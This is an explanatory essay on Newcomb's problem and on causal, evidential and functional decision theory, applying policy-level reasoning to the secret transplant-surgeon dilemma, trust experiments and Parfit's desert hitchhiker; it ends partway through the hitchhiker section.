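# Deciding by policy or by act in Newcomb's problem and in moral dilemmas

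## Newcomb's problem and the difference between judging acts and judging policies

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It describes a choice that looks best when judged as a single act but worst when judged as the policy of someone whose choices others can predict. The same pattern appears in moral dilemmas. A surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing one. Someone could break a promise that has already brought them all the good it ever will. A voter could stay home because one more vote will almost certainly not change the result. In each case, a person who adds up the consequences of the single act may reach an answer they would hate to see become general practice.

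A policy is a plan for what an agent does in every situation of a given kind. In act-level reasoning, an agent judges an option by the consequences of this one act, holding everything else fixed. In policy-level reasoning, an agent judges it by what follows if they are someone who chooses it in situations of this kind.

### The two boxes

A being with a long record of correct predictions has put two boxes in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being put the million in the opaque box if it had predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if it had predicted that you would two-box or choose at random. You know all this, and the being knows that you know it. The being need not be supernatural. Gardner gave most of his *Scientific American* column *Reflections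 on Newcomb's problem* (1974) to Nozick, who suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to check a theory of human psychology.

| | The being foresaw one box | The being foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the being has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in either case. You get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and few principles of choice look safer than the rule against taking a dominated option. Nozick added a variant in which the far side of the opaque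 box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. She knows whether the money is there, and if she wishes you well, she hopes you will take both boxes, whatever she sees.

The argument for one-boxing weighs each payoff by its probability given the choice. Write p for the chance that the being predicts correctly, and suppose that p is the same whichever choice you make and that money is worth its face value to you. Then the two options are worth:

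One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when p × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000. The predictor's accuracy, p, therefore has to be above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. At an accuracy of 90 percent, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000.

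The threshold is this low because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if a full box is more probable given that you take one box than given that you take both, by a margin greater than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here that ratio is one in a thousand. The same calculation applies to any moral choice between a small, certain gain and a large good that depends on what other people expect.

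People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a solution, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the terms of the problem. Philosophers lean slightly toward taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of them chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

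Both sides do the arithmetic correctly. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the conflict to two ways of drawing the payoff table. If the columns stand for what the being predicted, taking both boxes dominates. If they stand for whether the being is right or wrong, taking one box pays $1,000,000 or $0, and taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither choice then dominates, and the better one depends on how likely the being is to be right. Dominance is a safe guide only when the choice has no bearing on which column one is in. A student who reasons "I will pass or I will fail, and either way I would rather not have studied" ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

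The dispute is over what "bearing" means. Your choice in Newcomb's problem is excellent evidence about the contents of the box but has no influence on them. Nozick argued that evidence without influence should not count, using a case about a hereditary disease. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died of a genetic disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and he would certainly have passed it on to any child. The same gene inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he notices that choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should therefore play baseball, since nothing he does now can change who his father was.

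### Three theories of which connections count

Decision theorists have built these intuitions into general theories. Each theory ranks acts by expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use. Greene and Levinstein set out the formulas side by side in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*. Let a be an act, s a state of the world (here, whether the opaque box is full), and u(a, s) the value of the result of doing a in s. Σ means the sum over all states.

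Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out:

EDT value of a = Σ Pr(s | a) × u(a, s)

Pr(s | a) is the probability of s given that one does a. If the being is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

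Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results:

CDT value of a = Σ Pr(a □→ s) × u(a, s)

The expression a □→ s means "if I were to do a, s would be the case", where the "if" covers only what the act would cause. Taking a box cannot fill it or empty it, so the probability that it is full is the same number, q, for both options. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both whatever q is.

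That verdict depends on being sure of the causal facts. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out an effect. A person may fully accept CDT and still one-box because they are unsure how the setup works.

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, suspected that hardly anyone fully trusts either EDT or CDT. With a 99 percent predictor, EDT favours one-boxing until the smaller box holds $980,000, yet few one-boxers would be comfortable giving up $900,000, and few two-boxers would insist on both boxes if the smaller one held a single dollar. He proposed that an agent give each theory a weight and choose the act with the highest weighted total. If the weights add up to one, EDT needs a weight of only about 0.001 for the total to favour one-boxing in the original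 problem, because EDT puts one-boxing $979,000 ahead while CDT puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead. Nozick also had to accept a consequence he had once thought absurd, that the son in the disease case must give some weight to baseball.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory under which an agent can take one box and also ignore the gene. Under functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose the output of one's decision procedure that has the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted:

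FDT value of a = Σ Pr(my procedure outputs a □→ s) × u(a, s)

FDT's formula has the same form as CDT's but uses a different supposition. A follower of CDT imagines her hand moving differently and keeps the rest of the past fixed. A follower of FDT imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion everywhere it occurs, including in the being's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who trusts both and supposes that one shows 7336 will suppose that the other does too. This link, called algorithmic dependence, exists between two choices, or between a choice and a prediction of it, when the same or similar reasoning produces both.

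FDT gives the same figures as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two theories disagree about the disease case. A gene contains no model of anyone's deliberation, so a son who follows FDT treats his chance of illness as the same in either career and picks the career he prefers.

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice of boxes | Choice of career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One | Baseball |
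| CDT | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both | Academic |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One | Academic |

Some defenders of EDT would dispute the top right-hand entry, arguing that the son can already feel his own leaning towards scholarship, so his choice adds no evidence about the gene. But a version of EDT that uses this argument can end up recommending two boxes as well.

A harder problem for FDT is that it requires reasoning from logical impossibilities. If a procedure outputs "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as the sum comes to 7336, so asking what would happen if it gave the other output means supposing something logically impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason from such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Real agents also seldom share exactly the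 same procedure. Greene and Levinstein leave the required degree of similarity adjustable, and different settings can yield different advice. This matters a great deal when the agents are several million voters, though hardly at all in a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor.

The economist William Bamberger objected in a letter to Gardner that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, instead of asking what a given individual stands to gain from each option. He meant to point out an error, but he also described policy-level reasoning fairly, and a one-boxer could accept the description. CDT is a pure form of act-level reasoning, since its followers hold fixed everything that the present act does not cause. FDT applies policy-level reasoning to each choice, and in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent searches over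 whole policies instead of acts.

### What act consequentialism leaves open

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available act has better consequences. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences allow it. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write both views as problems of maximisation:

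Best act = the a that maximises Σ p(c | a) × v(c)

Best policy = the π that maximises the expected total of γᵗ × v(sₜ₊₁) over all times t

In the formula for acts, c is a complete set of consequences and v is its value. In the formula for policies, π specifies the act at every moment (or a probability for each possible act), s is the resulting state of the world, and γ is a discount that can give the distant future less weight. Card and Smith use "policy" for any set of rules that governs all situations.

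Rule consequentialists usually mean something more specific. Brad Hooker, whose version Greene and Levinstein discuss at length, asks which moral code would do the most good if an overwhelming majority of each new generation, which he sets at 90 percent, took it to heart, taking into account the burdens of teaching it. This differs from asking what follows if I am an agent of a certain kind. A person facing Newcomb's being does well to be a predictable one-boxer even if everyone else takes both boxes, and she need not ask what would happen if everybody shared her habits. Policy-level reasoning can therefore concern one person alone. Much of the argument over it in ethics goes wrong because people confuse "what if I were the sort of person who does this?" with "what if everybody did this?"

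The definition of act consequentialism is incomplete, because it ranks acts by their consequences and an agent seldom knows what those will be. Greene and Levinstein give the example of a doctor who can treat an irritating skin condition with either of two drugs. One relieves it safely. The other will very probably cure it but has a real chance of killing the patient. A doctor who did what would probably turn out best would choose the dangerous drug, which is plainly wrong. The remedy is to weigh good and bad results by their probabilities. Act consequentialism then has two parts, an account of the good and a decision theory. The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed taking ordinary decision theory and replacing the agent's own preferences with moral value.

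The recipe doesn't specify which decision theory to use. Suppose all the money in Newcomb's boxes will go to famine relief and the chooser cares only about human welfare. She can rank the four results in the table by her account of the good: $1,001,000 is best, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. But she still doesn't know whether to take one box or two, and further reflection on what makes lives go well won't settle it. Card and Smith's formula for the best act can be read as either EDT or CDT. As a plain conditional probability, p(c | a) is the quantity used in EDT, but their gloss on it, the probability that the consequences "will follow from" the act, sounds more like CDT.

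Moral philosophers have mostly taken the causal reading, often without comment. In ordinary English, "the consequences of an act" suggests the things the act brings about. Greene and Levinstein observe that ethicists often mention the choice between the causal and evidential versions but rarely discuss it in detail. Greene and Levinstein treat the causal version as standard, and replace CDT with FDT to build their own theory, generalized act consequentialism. An act consequentialist who uses CDT takes both boxes in the famine-relief case.

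The two-boxer and the act-level moral reasoner argue in the same way. The two-boxer treats the being's prediction as fixed and takes the extra $1,000. The act-level moral reasoner treats what other people have predicted, expected or decided as fixed and takes the extra benefit, which may be lives saved, the gain from breaking a promise or a free afternoon on election day. Both reason soundly given what they hold fixed. But if others can tell in advance that people reason this way, the situation they take as fixed is likely to be worse. The box will be empty, the patient will stay at home, or nobody will accept the promise.

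Newcomb's problem differs from the moral cases in two ways that could undermine the analogy. In Newcomb's problem the $1,000 and the million go to the same person, while in moral cases one person may gain and another lose. This makes no difference to a consequentialist who counts everybody's welfare equally, though it may matter a good deal to anyone else. The second difference is more serious. The being in Newcomb's problem predicted your choice in particular, whereas patients mostly form expectations about surgeons in general, and these may hardly vary with one surgeon's private inclinations. By the break-even calculation, if the good at stake is a thousand times the gain from the act, those expectations need to vary enough to shift the probability of that good by more than one part in a thousand. If they do not vary at all, the analogy gives no reason to forgo the gain.

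### Three ways a policy can matter

A policy of breaking promises may be bad because of what each breach causes, because others foresee the breaches, or because others reason in the same way and break their promises too.

The first of these is ordinary cause and effect. People find out what somebody has done and treat him differently afterwards. Nozick's lectures list many such effects. Announced principles let others rely on a person, but they also make his lapses easier to detect, which puts his reputation at risk. A person who lapses once is also more likely to lapse again, partly because he is discouraged. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is repeated, a player can answer betrayal with betrayal. Because the act causes all these effects, a follower of CDT counts every one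 of them. An act consequentialist who keeps a promise to protect his reputation has therefore not moved to policy-level reasoning.

CDT and EDT also agree that it is worth adopting a one-box policy before the being makes its prediction. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that they would try hard to settle on one box if the being had yet to make its prediction, and would take both if it had already made it, which is sound causal reasoning. Nozick imagined pills that turn people into consistent followers of one theory or the other, and pointed out that in a world with many Newcomb problems CDT itself would favour taking the EDT pill. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a follower of CDT would gladly sign a binding commitment to take one box, provided that it took effect before the prediction. The theories disagree only about what someone should do if they have taken no pill and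 signed no commitment, and face the boxes after the being has made its prediction.

Prediction is different because the being has already made its forecast, so the agent's act comes too late to change it. But the forecast would have been different if the agent had been someone who reasons differently. One-boxers care about this connection, and two-boxers dismiss it. FDT applies only if the forecast tracks how the agent decides. If the being would have made the same forecast about any agent, her policy makes no difference to it.

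The same problem can arise without a predictor when two people reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom may cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the first table, with "my twin cooperates" in place of "the being foresaw one box". David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Twins who follow CDT both defect and get $1,000 each, while twins who follow FDT both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Schmidtz and Wright defend defecting. They argue that if the same reasoning leads like-minded partners to cooperate independently, then my cooperation produces nothing, and I deceive myself if I think it produces my partner's. Followers of FDT agree that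 it causes nothing but deny that causation is the only connection that counts, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

How alike two people must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on the payoffs. With the sums above, they need to choose the same way only slightly more than half the time. In Greene and Levinstein's version of the game, two cooperators get $5 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $10 while the other player gets nothing. If x is the probability that the two choices match, cooperating is worth 5x and defecting is worth x + 10(1 − x), so cooperating is better only when x is above five-sevenths, or about 71 percent. Two strangers who merely share a profession or support the same party may well match less often than that.

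Only prediction and shared reasoning have the structure of Newcomb's problem, because in both the act doesn't change how anyone else behaves. The easiest way to tell them apart from ordinary causes is to imagine that nobody will ever learn what the agent did and that she will never face such a choice again. Reputation, example and habit then no longer matter, but predictions that others have already made and reasoning that they share with her still do.

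## A surgeon who could secretly kill one patient to save five

Moral philosophers use a standard case to test whether a consequentialist would kill one innocent person to save several others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks the reader to imagine being a surgeon whose transplants never fail. Five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man has come in for his yearly check-up, and his blood type suits all five. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Killing him anyway would save all five patients. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

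Thomson left open whether anyone would find out about the killing. Other versions make it secret, because an act consequentialist can easily explain why the surgeon shouldn't kill if people might find out.

### Why secrecy defeats the usual reply

The simplest reason for the surgeon to refuse is that people would find out. People who heard that surgeons kill patients for their organs would avoid hospitals until they were close to death, and many would die of treatable conditions. This is ordinary causal reasoning, since the killing causes the news and the news causes the deaths. Suppose that discovery would lead to 10,000 deaths. A surgeon who follows CDT should then refuse if the chance of discovery is above 4 in 10,000, and in a real hospital it would be far higher.

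The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets up the case so that this answer fails. The source of the organs stays secret, nobody catches the doctor, and she knows this with high probability even though many other people help with the operation. That confidence is hard to believe with so many people involved, but in a thought experiment we can stipulate any chance of discovery. Once that chance drops below 4 in 10,000, the same calculation favours killing. A classical utilitarian must then conclude that the surgeon is morally required to kill the young man.

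### The argument from what others can deduce

A writer with the pen name orthonormal (2011), in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, answered the secret version by changing the decision theory. The surgeon in the post follows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT in which an agent likewise chooses the output of her reasoning instead of a single act. The argument runs as follows:

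1. The surgeon cares about the welfare of people in general, not just the six in her hospital.
2. People are healthier if they see doctors for check-ups and when they fall ill.
3. The surgeon's choice comes from a way of reasoning that other people can follow too.
4. If that reasoning leads to killing, other people can work this out, even if no surgeon has yet killed anyone.
5. They will then stay away from any hospital whose surgeons reason in this way.
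6. The care they miss will cost more lives than the transplants save.
7. The reasoning therefore has the best results if it leads to refusal, so a surgeon who reasons well refuses, even when nobody would detect the killing.

The surgeon asks what would happen if "everyone at least as smart as me deduces that I would do X". Keeping the act secret doesn't help her, because patients fear her willingness to kill, which they could deduce without hearing about the act. In the usual reply, patients stay away because they have heard about it.

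Orthonormal gives no figures, but the break-even point is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of patients who stay away for a year because of the policy, and m the amount by which staying away raises each one's risk of death. Missed care then causes N × m deaths. If the policy leads to one killing a year, it saves four lives net, not counting those deaths, so it does more harm than good when N is greater than 4 ÷ m.

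| Added risk of death from staying away | Patients who cancel out one killing by staying away |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 |

In a city with 200,000 patients, where avoiding care adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the policy breaks even if 2 percent of patients stay away. If 3 percent do, six people die for lack of care, and the policy causes two more deaths each year than it prevents. The risks in the table are only illustrations, but at any of them a fairly small loss of trust would make the policy a bad one.

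Judging by the same figures, these patients would seem to be overreacting. With one killing a year, each patient has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being the victim, and someone who stays away to escape that danger takes on a risk 200 times as large. The policy also saves five people for every one it kills, so a patient who doesn't know which group he will be in is safer with it. A commenter on the post made much the same point but predicted that people would feel endangered anyway because they judge small risks badly. The commenter would have voted for such a policy if people could learn to judge risks correctly.

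The argument therefore works only if patients can reconstruct the surgeon's reasoning but do not weigh the danger calmly. Its defenders can answer that patients would not know how large the danger was. Staying away would be safer if there were more than 200 killings a year in the city, and because the killings are secret, nobody outside the operating theatre would know whether there was one a year or more than 200.

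### Can patients work out how a surgeon thinks?

Other commenters doubted that patients could deduce this. One guessed that well under 0.1 percent of people have the concepts needed even to wonder whether a doctor follows timeless decision theory. Others replied that patients don't need the theory, because they judge how far they can trust doctors by imagining how a doctor thinks. The few who do understand the reasoning can also warn their friends and relatives, who will believe them without following the details.

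These replies make it plausible that patients know roughly what doctors in general are like. But the surgeon's policy matters as it does in Newcomb's problem only if patients' expectations depend on how she in particular reasons. If she alone has privately concluded that she should kill, patients will expect her to refuse, as they would any surgeon, and will keep coming. Her policy then doesn't lead anyone to miss care, and FDT recommends the killing just as CDT does.

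The larger the possible panic, the less the surgeon's willingness to kill has to raise its chance before she should refuse. If all 200,000 patients in the city stayed away for a year at an added risk of 1 in 1,000, 200 of them would die. Killing one patient to save five saves a net four lives, so she should refuse if her willingness to kill raises the chance of such a panic by more than 4 in 200, or 2 percentage points. In a country of 300 million people, the same panic would kill 300,000, and the threshold would fall to about 1 in 75,000. One surgeon's private conclusions may well raise the chance of a city panic by less than 2 percentage points, but it is much harder to be sure that they raise the chance of a national one by less than 1 in 75,000. If other surgeons reason as she does, the link to public expectations is stronger, but she must also count the lives that their killings save.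 With a hundred such surgeons, the national threshold rises to 1 in 750.

One commenter insisted that the thought experiment should stipulate that nobody will ever suspect the surgeon of reasoning like this. Orthonormal replied that a surgeon would need an implausibly large advantage in knowledge over everyone else to be sure of that, and that a surgeon who followed updateless decision theory would refuse to kill the patient even then. Under this theory, an agent picks the policy that would have looked best before she learned which situation she was in. In some situations she might have faced, patients suspect their doctors of having such an advantage, and a policy of killing whenever she could do so undetected would frighten them away.

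The answer based on updateless decision theory is demanding, because the surgeon has to let five actual patients die for the sake of people in situations she knows are not real. If she thinks those situations were improbable to begin with, operating may be the correct choice even under updateless decision theory.

It also matters how finely the surgeon may describe her situation. No two cases are exactly alike, as a commenter noted, so she could adopt a policy of killing only when the patient has some unique feature, and nobody else would have reason to be afraid. The natural reply is that differences with little effect on the lives at stake should not count. This seems right, but she could still make an exception for differences that do affect them, such as the number of people saved. If one death could save 1,000 people, the net gain would be 999 lives. If each patient who avoided the hospital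 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying as a result, nearly a million would have to avoid it to cancel that gain.

A rule consequentialist can condemn the secret killing even if patients can't tell what the surgeon intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rule utilitarians ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that let doctors take organs without consent whenever they believed it would do the most good. Doctors would misjudge many cases, and patients who knew the rule would be afraid to come in. They therefore reject the rule and judge the killing wrong. But other doctors' mistakes seem a strange reason to condemn an act by a doctor who knows she is not mistaken. Rule consequentialists can reply that nobody should claim a permission they would deny to others, and that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to mistakes than others. The doctor can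 answer that she would gladly give the same permission to anyone who really did know.

### What people infer from a willingness to sacrifice

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested how people treat someone who endorses killing one person to save several. They told American volunteers how another person had judged a moral dilemma. In most of their studies this was the footbridge case, where the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large stranger into its path. The volunteers then played a trust game with that person. Each volunteer had up to 30 cents and could send any share of it to their partner. The experimenters multiplied whatever the volunteer sent, and the partner could return any amount.

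In a version with real money, each of 144 volunteers dealt with a single partner. On average they sent 59 percent of their money to a partner who had judged the push wrong and 40 percent to one who had approved of it. They also expected a partner who had rejected the push to give more back. Volunteers who themselves approved of pushing showed no clear preference for either kind of partner, so disagreement alone does not seem to explain the gap. In a separate study, volunteers thought better of a partner's morals if the partner had found it very difficult to approve of the push, but they did not send that partner noticeably more money.

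Everett and colleagues varied the dilemma to see what people were reacting to:

| Dilemma | Sent to a partner who rejects the killing | Sent to a partner who endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Push a stranger off a footbridge (real money) | 59% | 40% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor instead | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley towards one worker | 53% | 59% |
| Stab a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 51% | 64% |

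The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues concluded that people distrust a partner who would use somebody merely as a means, not everyone who accepts a death for the greater good. A surgeon who needs the young man's body to save her patients resembles the person who would push the stranger. For the transplant case, the most important difference between the soldier and the young man is that the soldier begs for death and the young man has refused.

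Later experiments have confirmed the footbridge result but also found limits to it. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful one by Bostyn and Roets (2017) in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. In *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap among 159 Chinese volunteers. Both groups first entrusted just under six of their ten tokens to a partner they knew nothing about. They then entrusted 3.73 tokens if their next partner approved of the push and 6.89 if the partner rejected it. The gap was smaller when the dilemma involved a switch instead of a push.

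In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) got a different result with a dilemma much closer to the surgeon's. A doctor in a military hospital can save a room of patients from leaking gas by venting it into a room with one soldier in it. In the final sample of 930 participants, those who favoured venting the gas entrusted about 2.7 more credits out of ten to partners who agreed with them than to partners who disagreed, and those who opposed it entrusted about 1.5 more. Most participants favoured venting, so on average they placed more trust in people who would sacrifice the soldier. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that people mainly trust those who share their moral views. Since almost everyone disagrees with the transplant surgeon, this suggests that most people would still distrust her.

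These experiments all support the claim that patients would shun a surgeon if they knew how she reasoned. They offer much less support for the claim that patients could find this out, because the experimenters told the volunteers what the partner thought. Molly Crockett, who co-wrote the 2016 studies, discussed this kind of inference with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. She explained that she cannot get inside another person's head but can learn what they value from their judgments and decisions. The secret surgeon takes care to hide such evidence from her patients.

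People's inferences about character can also be wrong. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018), other participants expected people who rejected the trapdoor killing to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers than people who endorsed it, but those who rejected it were neither. Endorsing a killing is presumably a better guide to whether someone would kill than to whether they would share 60 cents. Still, the argument from deducible reasoning depends on the public reading character accurately, and this result is a reason not to assume that it does.

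Organ donation is the nearest real counterpart to the transplant case. Doctors there work under the "dead donor rule", which forbids them to cause a donor's death by taking organs. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reported on new guidelines meant to protect donors during a procedure that keeps blood flowing through the organs, and on bioethicists' remaining doubts about it. The dispute shows that people still worry about protecting donors, but we can't infer from it how many people fear would drive away. Counting the people who left donor registers after a scandal, such as the one over organ procurement in the United States in 2025, would help to estimate N in the calculation above. But it would measure how people react to exposed wrongdoing, an ordinary causal effect that a follower of CDT already considers, and wouldn't show that people can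 sense a willingness that nobody has exposed.

### Worlds where nobody stays away

The only reason this argument gives against the killing is that patients would stay away, so it doesn't rule out the killing if they would not. Orthonormal admitted having no idea how to judge a world where people didn't mind that doctors might do this, as long as it saved the most lives. But N is zero in that world, so under the formula each killing saves four lives net and the surgeon should operate. One commenter accepted this and thought such a society would probably be considerably better off than ours, but added that a consequentialist should not behave as if she already lived there.

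Another commenter, Yvain, changed the case so that avoiding hospitals would not protect anyone. In Yvain's version, a government passes a law that lets the police openly kill anyone whose organs could save five or more patients. Nobody has a reason to skip a check-up, yet the law seems about as disturbing as the secret surgeon. Yvain thought the original argument was true and important but did not identify the main reason the transplant case disturbs people.

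Others replied that the law would have many bad effects. It would give the state a pretext for killing people it disliked. Citizens would avoid genetic tests, bribe officials, go into hiding or damage their own health to make their organs useless. These would be strong objections to any real law like this, but a critic can keep changing the details to avoid them. One critic imagined an incorruptible and infallible machine that did the selecting and killing. The defenders answered that people would still live in fear and harm themselves to escape.

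One defender conceded that the practical harms are not directly what disturbs people, but predicted that a less harmful version, such as a law that applied only to prisoners serving long sentences, would also seem less disturbing. Someone else soon objected that such a law would give the state a reason to hand out longer sentences. The prediction may be right for many versions of the law, but it is least convincing for a version with no bad side effects, under which an innocent person is still killed against his will.

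### The young man's claim

Even where the argument gives the right answer, it may do so for the wrong reason. It treats the young man's death as one life lost, outweighed by the five saved, and rules out killing him only when the harm to strangers who would skip their check-ups is large enough. If each person who stays away runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying as a result, the surgeon must refuse when 4,001 people would stay away and must kill when only 3,999 would. Nothing about the young man differs between the two cases, and most people would think that killing him would wrong him in both.

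Thomson explains the wrong by the young man's right to life. She adopts Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, so the greater good of saving five people is not enough to justify infringing that right. She then has to explain why a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, since he also kills one person to save five. She answers that the bystander redirects something that already threatens people, and that turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. The surgeon doesn't redirect the organ failure that threatens her five patients, but cuts the young man open. Thomson admitted that she did not find it clear why redirecting a threat should be an exception.

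Consequentialists have tried to explain why the surgeon must not kill the one patient by changing what counts as a bad result. They can count a killing as worse than five deaths from natural causes. But if the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, the surgeon would prevent five killings by committing one. Consequentialists can instead say that each agent should give special weight to killings she commits herself. But Thomson had already imagined a surgeon who poisoned the five for their money and now repents. He will have killed five people if he lets them die and only one if he operates, yet she thought it plain that he must not operate. Policy-level reasoning explains this verdict better, because patients would have good reason to fear a surgeon who kills one of them to save people he had poisoned.

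Another reply is that the intuition is unreliable. A defender of consequentialism argues in the blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) that the surgeon's act looks morally reckless, and that we remain averse to recklessness even when the story stipulates that everything will turn out for the best. On this view, it is much harder than most people realise to find a realistic case in which an act has the best expected results and still seems repugnant after reflection. This is a good reason to distrust quick verdicts about secret operations in which a dozen assistants stay silent. But it doesn't show that the young man has no claim, since a person who fully accepted the stipulations could still believe that his refusal should settle the matter.

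In a variant from the comments on orthonormal's post, the five patients could draw lots among themselves, with the loser's healthy organs going to the other four. If their tissues match, five of the six people survive, the same number as if the surgeon killed the young man. A consequentialist who looks only at the number of survivors has to rank the two plans equally, even though the five would have agreed to the risk and the young man did not.

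The best defence of the policy-level argument is that it counts his claim indirectly. Strangers would stay away because they, like him, object to being killed for someone else's benefit, and their fear gives his objection weight in the calculation. This works as long as most people share the objection. If everybody else were content with the practice, his refusal would weigh no more than one man's wish to live against five. Unlike the argument from deducible reasoning, Thomson's account would still protect him in that society.

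## A promise that can be broken once it has served its purpose

The argument about the surgeon is weakest where it depends on patients responding to how she in particular reasons, because patients mostly judge surgeons as a group. Promises are closer to Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts a promise is usually judging one particular person, and he has to judge what the promiser will do after the promise has brought her everything she wanted from it.

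### The driver in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard example in the 1980s. You are dying in a desert when a driver stops. He will take you to the city only if you will pay him from a cash machine there. He cannot make you pay once you arrive, but he is good at judging whether you will. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the fare is $1,000, being left to die is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. You can foresee what you will do in the city, so if you won't pay, you cannot sincerely promise to.

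Suppose that the driver judges correctly with probability p, whichever kind of person you are, and count being left in the desert as zero. Then the two dispositions are worth:

Being a payer: p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = p × $999,000

Being a refuser: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Being a payer is better when p × $1,999,000 is more than $1,000,000, so the driver's accuracy, p, has to be above 0.50025. At 99 percent accuracy, the driver saves 99 percent of payers and 1 percent of refusers, so being a payer is worth $989,010 on average and being a refuser is worth $10,000. Higher fares require a more accurate driver. If he is right 55 percent of the time, being a payer is better only when the fare is below about $182,000.

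More generally, being a payer is better if the driver is more than about 1.001 times as likely to rescue a payer as a refuser. You would have no selfish reason to be a payer if the driver were kind enough to take everybody or too suspicious to take anybody.

Once you reach the city, you are safe whether or not you go to the cash machine, so paying costs you $1,000 and gains you nothing. A follower of CDT therefore keeps the money. So does a follower of EDT, although she would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. In the city she already knows that the driver rescued her, so learning that she is about to pay would only be bad news. Since both can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them both behind.

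A follower of FDT pays, because if her reasoning in the city led her to refuse, the driver would probably have foreseen this and driven on without her. She therefore takes into account the possibility of being left behind, even though she knows it did not happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, a variant they credit to the philosopher Gary Drescher. You can see the $1,000 in one box and whatever is in the other. The being put in the million only if it foresaw that, on seeing both boxes full, you would leave the $1,000 behind. If the hitchhiker has $1,000 in the bank, and it counts for the same even if she dies and leaves it to her heirs, the payoffs match exactly:

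| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Helped, and gives up the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Helped, and keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Not helped | $1,000 | $1,000 |

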